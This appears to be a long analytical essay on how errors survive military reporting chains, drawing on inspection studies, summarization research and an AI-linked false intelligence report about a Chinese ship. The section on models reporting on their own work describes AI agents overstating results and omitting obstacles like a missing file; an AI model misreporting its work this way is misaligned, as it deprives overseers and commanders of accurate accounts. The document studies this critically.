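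Second checkers missed more errors when the first checker was a machine. For *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half of them received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with about 95% of the defects marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, these students found 3.3 on average, while students working alone found 4.2, so the share missed roughly doubled, from 16% to 34%. Both groups moved the viewing window over almost all of every board, took their time and rated their effort as high, so a supervisor watching them would have noticed nothing wrong.

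Most readers in a command chain are like the second inspector who can see the marks, because they start from a finished text someone else has written. To make the check blind, a second officer would have to summarize the patrol reports without seeing the first officer's version, and someone would have to compare the two. That roughly doubles the work, which is presumably why staffs seldom do it for routine reports.

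### Organizations that catch errors early

From the mid-1980s, researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which could fail disastrously on any day but rarely did. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described what they saw aboard two American aircraft carriers.

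One of their examples is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane. Before each landing, crews set four engines below deck for the plane's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. The engines are in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand, so one team's mistake does not spread to the others. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as two stations repeat the settings. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but they listen for any departure from the expected routine and react to it almost at once.

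Navy veterans told Rochlin and colleagues that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million settings.

Having many listeners helps, and so does their knowledge of each other's jobs, which lets them tell when a setting is wrong for the plane on approach. They can also act on what they notice. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations if something looks dangerous, without asking anyone first. Superiors don't punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulate one who was right. A staff officer reading "armed group of five" at brigade may have neither advantage, because nothing in the sentence looks unusual and questioning it means holding up a commander who wants an answer.

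Karl Weick, an organizational theorist in the same group of researchers, called reliability "a dynamic non-event", a phrase that Reason quotes. People prevent accidents by constantly making small adjustments, and when they succeed, there is little to notice or count. On the carriers, crews did not have to report a wrong setting that someone corrected in time, so no record of those errors exists. The one-in-a-million figure covers only the errors that no one corrected in time, so the crews may have made very few mistakes, or made thousands and caught nearly all of them.

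Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aircraft carriers do not refute Perrow. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a crew can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Air traffic controllers likewise keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to fix a mistake. On this view, both operations are safe because they are loosely coupled. The paper also considers redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

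The reliability of flight decks also doesn't show that the rest of the navy is reliable. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, cautions that the units in the original studies did not necessarily represent the organizations around them. According to APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, the American submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001 partly because two crew members did not question their captain, although their jobs required it. The *Gettysburg* also belonged to a carrier's strike group. These objections limit how widely the carrier findings apply, but the flight deck's methods are still worth copying where readers have their own information and enough time to use it.

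### The arithmetic of a five-link chain

A simple model shows why it matters whether a chain makes few mistakes or catches many. Suppose the chain has *n* links, each of which adds an average of *e* new errors to a message and has a detection rate of *d*.

An error already present at the source has to get past every link. If the links work independently, multiplying their miss rates of 1 − *d* gives its chance of reaching the top:

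(1 − *d*)^*n*

New errors have fewer readers to get past. The last link's errors go straight to the decision-maker, those from the link before face one reader, and the first link's errors face *n* − 1. Adding these up gives the expected number of new errors in a message when it reaches the top:

*e* + *e*(1 − *d*) + … + *e*(1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1) = *e*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*) / *d*

The table compares two chains of five links. All the input figures are invented.

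| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| New errors per message at each link (*e*) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate at each link (*d*) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New errors per message reaching the top | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Source errors that survive | 17% | 59% |

Chain B makes fewer errors of its own than Chain A and delivers fewer of them, but it passes on more than three times as many of the errors already in its sources. Which chain serves the commander better depends on how many errors the sources contain. If 100 messages start with 5 errors, Chain A delivers about 15 errors in total and Chain B about 11. If they start with 20, Chain A delivers about 17 and Chain B 20. The two chains deliver the same number of errors when the sources contain roughly 13 per 100 messages.

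Someone who judged the chains by counting the mistakes each link adds would always choose Chain B. It is natural to test a language model the same way, by giving it a report and counting the mistakes it makes in the summary. This measures *e* for the model, but not how many errors in the original report a person would have noticed while writing the summary by hand. A chain like A could become like B if software wrote cleaner messages than people do and readers read less carefully as a result.

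A link's position matters too. In Chain A, the last link introduces 5 of the 14 new errors that reach the top per 100 messages, while the first introduces only about one. Both make mistakes at the same rate, but four more readers see the first link's work.

### What shared blind spots do

The formulas assume that each link misses errors independently of the others. But all five links could miss the same error if nothing in the text reveals it. "Two possible children" was such an error, because readers couldn't tell from the phrase that the screeners had been sure.

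Keep Chain A's average miss rate at 0.7 for every link, but let all five links miss together one time in five. In the other four cases out of five they miss independently, at a rate that keeps the average the same:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7

The chance that a source error reaches the top is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625^5 = 0.28

An error's chance of surviving rises from 17% to 28%, although no reader has become worse. An inspector who tested the five links separately would measure a 70% miss rate at each and could not tell this chain from the original. To see the difference, the inspector would have to plant errors at the source and count how many reached the top.

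Adding readers also helps little if they share the blind spot. Ten independent links would let only 3% of source errors through, but ten links with the shared blind spot would let 21% through, and adding more of the same kind could not bring that below 20%. A reader who can see something the others can't, such as the patrol's own words, might catch some of that 20%. Links that use the same language model may share a blind spot for a different reason, if the model tends to make or overlook the same mistakes each time.

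### What the formulas leave out

Real detection rates vary along a chain. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, a study of factory quality control, reports that inspectors found a smaller share of defects with each reinspection. Also, *e* and *d* are not independent. In the document experiment, people checked less carefully after a reliable first reader, so a fall in *e* at one link can lower *d* at the next.

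The model weights all errors equally. A link that corrects every misspelled name but misses every wrong grid reference could have a high detection rate and still get people killed. The formulas also follow a message to only one decision-maker, but an order may go to a dozen platoons that all act on the same mistake. They leave out time, so a correction that arrives a minute after a missile launch counts as a success.

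Readers can also "correct" things that were right. In Cymek's second experiment, pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the model's terms, the Predator crew's "possible" both corrected an error from an earlier link and introduced a new one.

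## What language models change when they summarize and pass on messages

When a language model writes the text at a link, we again need to know how many errors it adds and how many existing errors it catches. Researchers have mostly measured the errors it adds. Their results range from almost no loss after six retellings to losing two-thirds of the facts. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether they told the model to copy a message or to pick out its important parts.

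### Six ways to change a message

The table returns to the fictional patrol. Each row shows one kind of distortion that a summary can introduce.

| Distortion | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Two pickups at the culvert. Bad light, 800 meters." | "Two pickups at the culvert." |
| Lost hedge | "One man is possibly armed." | "One man is armed." |
| Overgeneralization | "Two of the nine trucks we searched this week carried weapons." | "Trucks on the east road carry weapons." |
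| Merged sources | "The patrol saw men at the culvert. A shopkeeper said strangers had asked about the road." | "The patrol and a shopkeeper reported strangers at the culvert." |
| Changed time or number | "Seen at 05:40, reported at 06:15." | "Seen at 06:15." |
| Invented filler | "Two pickups at the culvert." | "Two pickups at the culvert. No civilians nearby." |

All six summaries read smoothly, and a reader at brigade could not spot any of the changes without the report. Merging the sources made the shopkeeper seem to be a second witness to the culvert, although the shopkeeper never mentioned it. The line about civilians is worse than leaving them out, because a commander who noticed the omission might have asked about them.

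People make the same changes, as the staffs in the patrol example did, but there are specific reasons to expect a model to make some of these changes more than others.

### Why hedges and limits go first

A writer shortening a text looks for words the sentence can do without. Deleting "possibly" from "one man is possibly armed" leaves a grammatical sentence on the same subject, while deleting "armed" leaves it incomplete. Conditions, dates and attributions are often as easy to remove as hedges. Shortening also encourages writers to merge reports, because two reports about the same road take fewer words as one sentence. If the two reports give different times and the summary has room for only one, it has to omit the other.

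Training may also make summaries too confident and too broad. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward the ones people prefer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) suggests that people may give lower ratings to answers that hedge or make narrow, complicated points. A model would then learn to sound confident and make broad claims. The paper cites studies in which this kind of training made models overconfident or less able to hedge.

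Their own evidence for this explanation is weaker. A preview version of ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralized less than most of the other new models they tested, which they take as a sign that overgeneralization increases as developers finish a product. But that is one model, and Anthropic's finished Claude models overgeneralized slightly less than the preview did, so training a model to be helpful evidently doesn't have to make it overgeneralize.

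Models invent filler because they build text by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. In a military report, a remark about civilians plausibly follows a sighting, so a model may add one whether or not anyone checked for civilians.

### Overgeneralized science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of abstracts and full articles from leading science and medical journals. They compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the source and counted how often a model broadened them in one of three ways: turning a finding about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

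One abstract, for example, reported that doctors could safely and successfully perform a vein procedure on patients with severely blocked circulation in a leg. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the abstract's conclusion covered only whether the procedure was safe and could be completed, not whether it cured the patient.

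Four of the newer models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts. The next table shows the share of each model's summaries that contained at least one conclusion broader than the source's.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

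With the plain request, the six newer models broadened a conclusion in 210 of their 600 summaries and narrowed one in 18. Like the human biases that Campbell described in 1958, these errors mostly go in one direction, so a second summary from the same model is unlikely to cancel out the errors in the first.

The percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include small changes, such as writing that surgery "is associated with" less cancer where the abstract had "was associated with". That is close to a matter of style in a medical summary, but the same change of tense in a patrol report could send a platoon to an empty road. "Two pickups are at the culvert" means they are there now, and the patrol only knew they were there at 05:40.

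Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for these models as for the experts. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, so they resemble an experienced intelligence officer more than a tired clerk.

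Warning the models against inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that naming the mistake makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Many chat programs don't let users change this setting.

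The newest models in the study were on the market by March 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what GenAI.mil's models do in late 2026. The spread between models of roughly the same age is more useful. An army that knows only that its staff use "AI" to summarize reports would have to measure its own rate to find out whether it is closer to 14% or 71%.

### The asylum interview pilot

A British government trial involved paperwork closer to that of a command chain. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarizes interviews with asylum seekers, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week rounds in 2024, officials with the tool took an average of 23 minutes less to review transcripts than colleagues without it, a 32% reduction.

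Before any official saw a summary, technical specialists checked it. They removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information. That may sound tolerable for a single summary, but staffs often combine many. If a staff built a daily report from ten summaries like these without the check, and the faults occurred independently, the chance of including at least one faulty summary would be:

1 − 0.91^10 = 0.61

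Reviewers who sampled the final decisions found about the same quality with and without the tool. That is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, including the specialists, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the faulty 9% had gone through. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time. The evaluation gives no error rate for officials' own notes, so we can't tell whether 9% is better or worse than their rate without the tool.

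Six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. Some interviewees saved hardly any time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A separate tool for searching policy documents supplied references, and 79% of its 39 survey respondents were confident that it represented those documents accurately. The two tools did different jobs, so the references may not explain the gap.

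According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office had not yet put the summarizing tool into operational use. In the pilot, an official who doubted a summary could open the transcript, but a brigade commander reading a summary of company reports often has no comparable record to check.

### When a model reports on its own work

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, often also writes the report on that task, so the reader depends on it for both the source and the summary. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether leading models could invent a technique for training AI that matched one from a recent paper they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups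 made the results sound better than they were.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, in two tests, its new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

Failing to mention a missing file has the same effect as the unreported fault in the *Gettysburg*'s identification system. If an agent searches a week of drone logs and reports that it found no vehicles, the commander will take that as evidence that the road was quiet. That evidence is much weaker if the agent could not open half the logs. A reader who checked the report against the logs the agent opened would find nothing wrong.

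### Copying a brief six times

In a command chain, one summary usually becomes the source for another. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested this under favorable conditions, with every model told to pass on everything. The first model received a short brief containing twelve facts, such as the owner of a task, a deadline and something the reader must not do. It reissued the complete brief for the next model, which saw only that version, and so on for six hops. A grading model answered twelve questions from each message, and software compared the answers with the original facts.

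When Zeng used DeepSeek-v4-flash, a capable model, in June 2026, it kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops in each of five message formats. With the best format, ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, the model kept every fact. When Zeng also asked it to decide at each hop which item was most urgent and why, it wrote 24–53% more text, but the accuracy of the brief barely changed.

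This seems to conflict with the finding that warning models against inaccuracies made their summaries worse. One possible explanation is that Zeng's instruction specified what to keep, which the warning did not. But the tasks and models also differed, so the wording may not be the reason.

Zeng then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. A unit without a reliable connection to a data center might have to use a model this size. The small model lost far more, and the format made a large difference.

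| Message format | Facts kept after one hop | Facts kept after six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 82% |
| Fixed form with six headings | 80% | 75% |
| One labeled line per fact | 77% | 62% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 82% | 61% |

The small model lost about a fifth of the facts when it first put the brief into the fixed form, but it lost few of the rest at later hops. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a stable place at every hop. With prose, the model lost fewer facts at first but continued to lose a few at each hop. If both trends continued, the form would preserve more facts than prose after nine or ten hops, which is more than most reports pass through. For a short chain, a clear instruction to keep every fact looks at least as good as a form, and the choice made little difference with the stronger model.

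Zeng also planted an error. After the third hop, software replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong but plausible one, changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov" in one brief. Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. The error did not spread to the other eleven facts, which fared about as well as in matching chains without it.

Correct names survived at almost the same rate, 86–100%. So when a wrong name disappeared, the small model had probably dropped it as it sometimes drops correct names, rather than detected the error. The detection rate for this kind of error was close to zero, so a chain that copies messages perfectly also passes every such error to the top.

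In this test, Zeng planted errors only in the small model's chains, and nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name. Even a perfect reader could not have corrected it from the text alone, though an officer might have known that nobody called Petrov worked there. The test doesn't show whether a strong model would notice an error that the text does expose, such as a count of five men followed by descriptions of six.

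### Passing on "the important parts"

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave their models more freedom by telling each copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a text with the next. They started with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, marked 26 pieces of information in it, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. At the end, an average of 8.8 pieces (34%) remained, in a text of about 50 words.

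No command chain has 100 links, but most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so about half were gone after a single retelling. Quotations, percentages and attributed claims also disappeared quickly. The name of the city survived in every chain. The final readers learned where the renovation would happen and roughly what it would cost, but usually not that a councilman thought the budget was likely to grow.

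In another experiment, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners ranged from very hesitant to absurdly certain. They began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they had all settled near 4.4. For a commander, this convergence could be as much of a problem as a steady drift toward certainty. If a solid report and a shaky one arrive in the same moderately confident tone, the commander can't tell which to rely on. The controller in Uruzgan had this problem when the rifle and the children both reached him as "possible".

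The models also dropped disagreements. They received a text that set out three views on data privacy and the trade-offs between them. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and 41% of the final texts no longer mentioned a trade-off. A lawyer's objection could disappear from a staff paper in the same way, without anyone deciding to overrule the lawyer.

The last rewrite had a separate effect on tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran anxious social media posts about a new job through the chains, and 96% still read as anxious after 100 steps. When they then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and more than half the posts sounded hopeful. These posts are very different from patrol reports, but an army that tests such a system should check the version the commander reads as well as the versions the software passes along.

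In each follow-up study, about 200 people read either an original text or the version from the end of a chain. Those who read the original library article got 81% of the factual questions right, while those who read the relayed version got 42% right. Only 1% of the relayed version's readers could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. They rated their version as less informative, so they noticed that something was missing.

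Readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible. On a seven-point scale, the rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the hesitant text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the overconfident one. Toning down an overconfident text is arguably an improvement, so part of that increase may be deserved. The result for the hesitant text is more worrying, because readers thought the relayed version's level of confidence was more appropriate even though they had no way of knowing how much confidence the evidence justified.

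### When the task itself forces a rewrite

Instructing a model to preserve everything doesn't guarantee that it will. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The models were instructed to keep all the original meaning, but every translation still required new wording.

One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten translations into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision and an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained, but with the wrong currency and the wrong event, so a check that only compared numbers would have missed the change.

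Translating through French, German and Dutch did much less damage than translating through Thai. A very low temperature also helped, as did a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and came out in 2023 and 2024, so current ones presumably lose less. Coalition headquarters and units that work with intercepted calls normally translate a message once or twice, not a hundred times.

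The steepest drop in accuracy comes from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), which tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model got 90.7% right when it was given the questions directly. In the relay version, the first copy of the model was told to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking without answering it, and each later copy received only the previous copy's message. Accuracy was 41.2% with two copies and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

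Much of that fall comes from the experiment's design. The last copy had to choose A, B, C or D for a question it had never seen, using a commentary that might not list the options. A brigade would have similar trouble if a battalion sent it advice on interpreting sightings near culverts but left out the sighting itself. The result therefore doesn't show how large a fall to expect normally when five models are put in a row.

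Ao and colleagues also tested a chain that passed on probabilities instead of prose. The first copy estimated the probability that each of the four options was correct, and the chain passed on those numbers. After three stages, 75.2% of the answers were right, compared with 58.1% for prose on the same 50 questions. As in other cases of uncertainty absorption, the last copy had none of the original evidence, but it did receive the first copy's confidence in each option.

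### Why copying loses so little

Ao and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain the gap between these experiments. Let *Y* be the fact the commander needs, such as whether there is a bomb at the culvert. Let *M*₀ be the source and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the successive versions of the message. Suppose that no link has any information of its own and that forecasts of *Y* earn a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. The total loss along a chain of *L* links is then:

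*I*(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*_(*L*−1) | *M*_*L*)

Each term is how much more a reader of the new version could learn about *Y* by also reading the previous one. The term is zero if the new version keeps everything relevant to *Y*. It is never negative, so a later link can't recover what an earlier one lost.

If a model copies well, every term stays close to zero and adding links does little harm. A model that picks out the important parts makes a new selection at each link, usually without information about what the commander will need. Later links can't restore what it cuts. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the last model to write up the library story for a human reader, the number of surviving facts rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

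The same reasoning may explain why their losses leveled off. After about 20 steps, the text contained little that the model tended to drop as unimportant, so it mostly copied the text from then on. A military chain of three to five links falls entirely within the early steps, where losses are steepest.

The experiments also differ in their models, texts and scoring, so the contrast between copying and selecting can't explain all the differences in their results. Mohamed and colleagues' test of stricter prompts is the best controlled, because only the instruction changed, but it covered one model and 30 documents.

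The theorem also describes an ideal reader who can use everything in the source. A real commander may decide better from a good summary than from the full 40,000 words, even though the summary contains less information. An extra model or human reader helps most when it has information of its own, because it can then improve on the message it received. When Ao and colleagues asked a model about invented entities it could not have heard of, giving it a database to consult raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On the ordinary questions, access to Wikipedia did not improve on the original 90.7%.

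A brigade has to cut most of what it receives, but it can have language models copy a few items exactly, such as the time, the source and any hedge, and compress the rest. This is the idea behind locked fields.

### People between the models

In all these relays, models pass text directly to other models. Ghafouri and Ferrara's participants read only the final text, and nobody edited the messages in between. In a command chain, an officer reads the model's summary, perhaps changes it, and sends it to another officer, whose own model may summarize it again. The results for models alone can't simply be added to those for people alone, because the officers and the models work from each other's text.

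People and models also tend to make different errors. Bartlett's volunteers lost names and numbers within a few retellings, while DeepSeek kept nearly all of them over six. People who passed on information about a disputed chemical preserved the sense of danger better than the facts, whereas Gemini made strong claims weaker and weak claims stronger. In a chain that includes both people and models, an officer who knows the corporal might restore a hedge that the model had dropped. But an officer who already expected a bomb might delete the only hedge the model had kept, and the next model would faithfully copy the altered message.

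## What language models add when they draft reports and orders

A reader who doubts a summary can check it against its source, but a draft may be based on only a few lines of notes. The model adds details to fill out the format. It also polishes the writing, which causes a separate problem because readers use rough writing to decide which reports to question.

### What rough writing tells a reader

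A battalion officer who reads forty reports a night can't check them all against the patrols' notes, so the officer looks for signs of trouble in the writing. Vague wording about one vehicle in an otherwise precise report suggests that the patrol didn't see it well. A missing time suggests that nobody noted it. A hedge such as "armed men (?)" shows that the writer hesitated. Readers also learn how each author usually writes. If a lieutenant who normally sends three lines sends a full page, something has probably unsettled him.

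Suppose two patrols send in the notes below, and a model turns each set into a report. All four texts are invented.

| Patrol's notes | Model's draft |
|---|---|
| "3 men w rifles at ford, machine gun on truck. Watched 20 min from 150 m, good light. Have photos." | "Patrol reports three armed men and a vehicle-mounted machine gun at the ford. Recommend continued monitoring." |
| "driver says cousin saw armed men nr pump house?? yest or day before. no name" | "Local reporting indicates armed men near the pump house in the past two days. Recommend continued monitoring." |

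Anyone who saw the notes would quickly know that the first report is reliable and the second should be checked by phone. In the drafts, the two reports seem to deserve about the same attention. The second draft contains no false statement about the men, and a careful reader would notice the phrase "local reporting", but it could describe either a trusted informant or a driver's cousin.

Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy set out a research program in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). They defined the term as communication between people in which a computer agent modifies, extends or generates messages on a sender's behalf, which covers everything from a suggested reply to a complete draft. They proposed comparing such tools by, among other things, how much of the message the agent changes and how far it acts without the sender's approval. They also asked how the tools would affect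 people's impressions of one another and their trust. In a command chain, those impressions help determine which messages get a second look.

When a model drafts reports, it can remove the rough writing that helps a reader decide which ones to check. Suppose that 20 of 100 reports rest on weak evidence, and that 12 of those 20 are roughly written, as are 8 of the 80 sound ones. An officer who has time to check 20 reports by phone picks the 20 rough ones and finds 12 of the weak reports, or 60%. If a model drafts all 100 in the same clean prose, the officer has to choose 20 at random and, checking just as carefully, finds an average of 4, or 20%.

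How much the officer loses depends on how closely the quality of the writing matched the quality of the evidence. If rough writing were equally common in sound and weak reports, the officer would lose nothing. Some excellent observers write badly, and a corporal who spells poorly may get a fairer reading if a model drafts his report.

### What happened to job applications

Labor economists have studied this question on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely the letters for coding jobs fitted the job descriptions. Before language models came into wide use, a letter tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring,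 because it took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

After language models became widespread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored letter, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

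Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation used data from before the change, and letters in the real market may not have become completely uninformative.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after it launched its writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and it fell most among experienced employers. Workers had used the tool for only about 17% of letters, yet the correlation also weakened for the rest. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, and employers had no way to tell. An officer who still writes every report without software could have the same trouble,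 because readers trust careful wording less once they know that software could have produced it.

Employers began to give more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. These scores may be a poor substitute for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else employers could observe about a worker, apart from the letter and the price, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The battalion officer could likewise rely on each company's past record, but even the best company sometimes has to report something it barely saw.

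The practical damage is less clear. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary. Workers sent most AI drafts with little or no editing, but an extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, which is about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. This may be because editing improved the letters, or because workers spent longer on jobs that suited them.

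Job applicants compete, so they have more reason to look better than they are in an application than a patrol does in a report. But an employer can talk to an applicant before hiring, while a brigade commander may have only the patrol's report.

Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks military analysts face a similar loss. He co-wrote a 2026 paper on how models make people's language and reasoning more alike. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, he said that AI drafting "washes away signals about who the author is", which a reader needs to evaluate the information. He also fears that experienced analysts will rely less on the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions, because models tend toward tidy, step-by-step reasoning. Both points are plausible, but they apply general research on language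 models to intelligence work, and nobody has yet shown how often an analyst's style used to alert a commander to a bad report.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-known military case became public on September 18, 2026, in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

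Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, received from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

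The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

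This was uncertainty absorption, like the battalion's "possibly laying a bomb" in the fictional patrol case. Here, though, the analyst may have known little more about the reasoning than the readers did.

The second use of AI changed only the layout, but Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A correctly formatted report used to show that somebody had spent time on it. Filling in the sections by hand might also have led the analyst to reread the evidence. It is hard to say how much the AI formatting mattered, because a report typed by hand could have contained the same false claim.

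All of this comes from four unnamed people, not all of whom vouched for every part. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's wording. Two sources described the boarding party, and one of them and another source described the aircraft. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters responded to CNN.

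Other outlets blurred these details within a day. Ynet attributed the claims about both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, attributed the claim about the aircraft to "two others", which changed the count from three people to four. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blamed the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, whereas CNN blamed the chatbot. The main events are the same in every version, but the retellings make the evidence for the aircraft seem stronger than it is.

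CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, whether the cargo posed any threat, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is hard to judge how bad the mistake was without knowing the cargo, because mistaking industrial pumps for uranium plant parts would be more understandable than mistaking furniture for them.

The published facts also fit several errors. The chatbot may have misread the manifest or connected it to an intercept about another shipment. It may also have suggested a nuclear use as one possibility, which the analyst or the second round of AI then stated as fact. Someone could have caught a misreading by opening the manifest, but could have discovered that a possibility had been restated as fact only by checking the chatbot's first answer.

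Intelligence officers have made similar mistakes without a chatbot. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One case from 2026 can't show that language models have made such errors more common. But according to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable AI errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them when selecting targets. Schuler adds that systems and safety procedures vary across military and intelligence organizations.

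The case shows that a false claim could pass through a large organization without its readers stopping it. The people preparing the raid had a document that looked normal, and a late review of its basis, rather than doubt about its wording, revealed the problem.

### A brigade that drafted its orders with AI

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, make a good case for using AI to draft orders sent down the chain of command. They served on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

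Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer stood at a map wearing a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct Army format.

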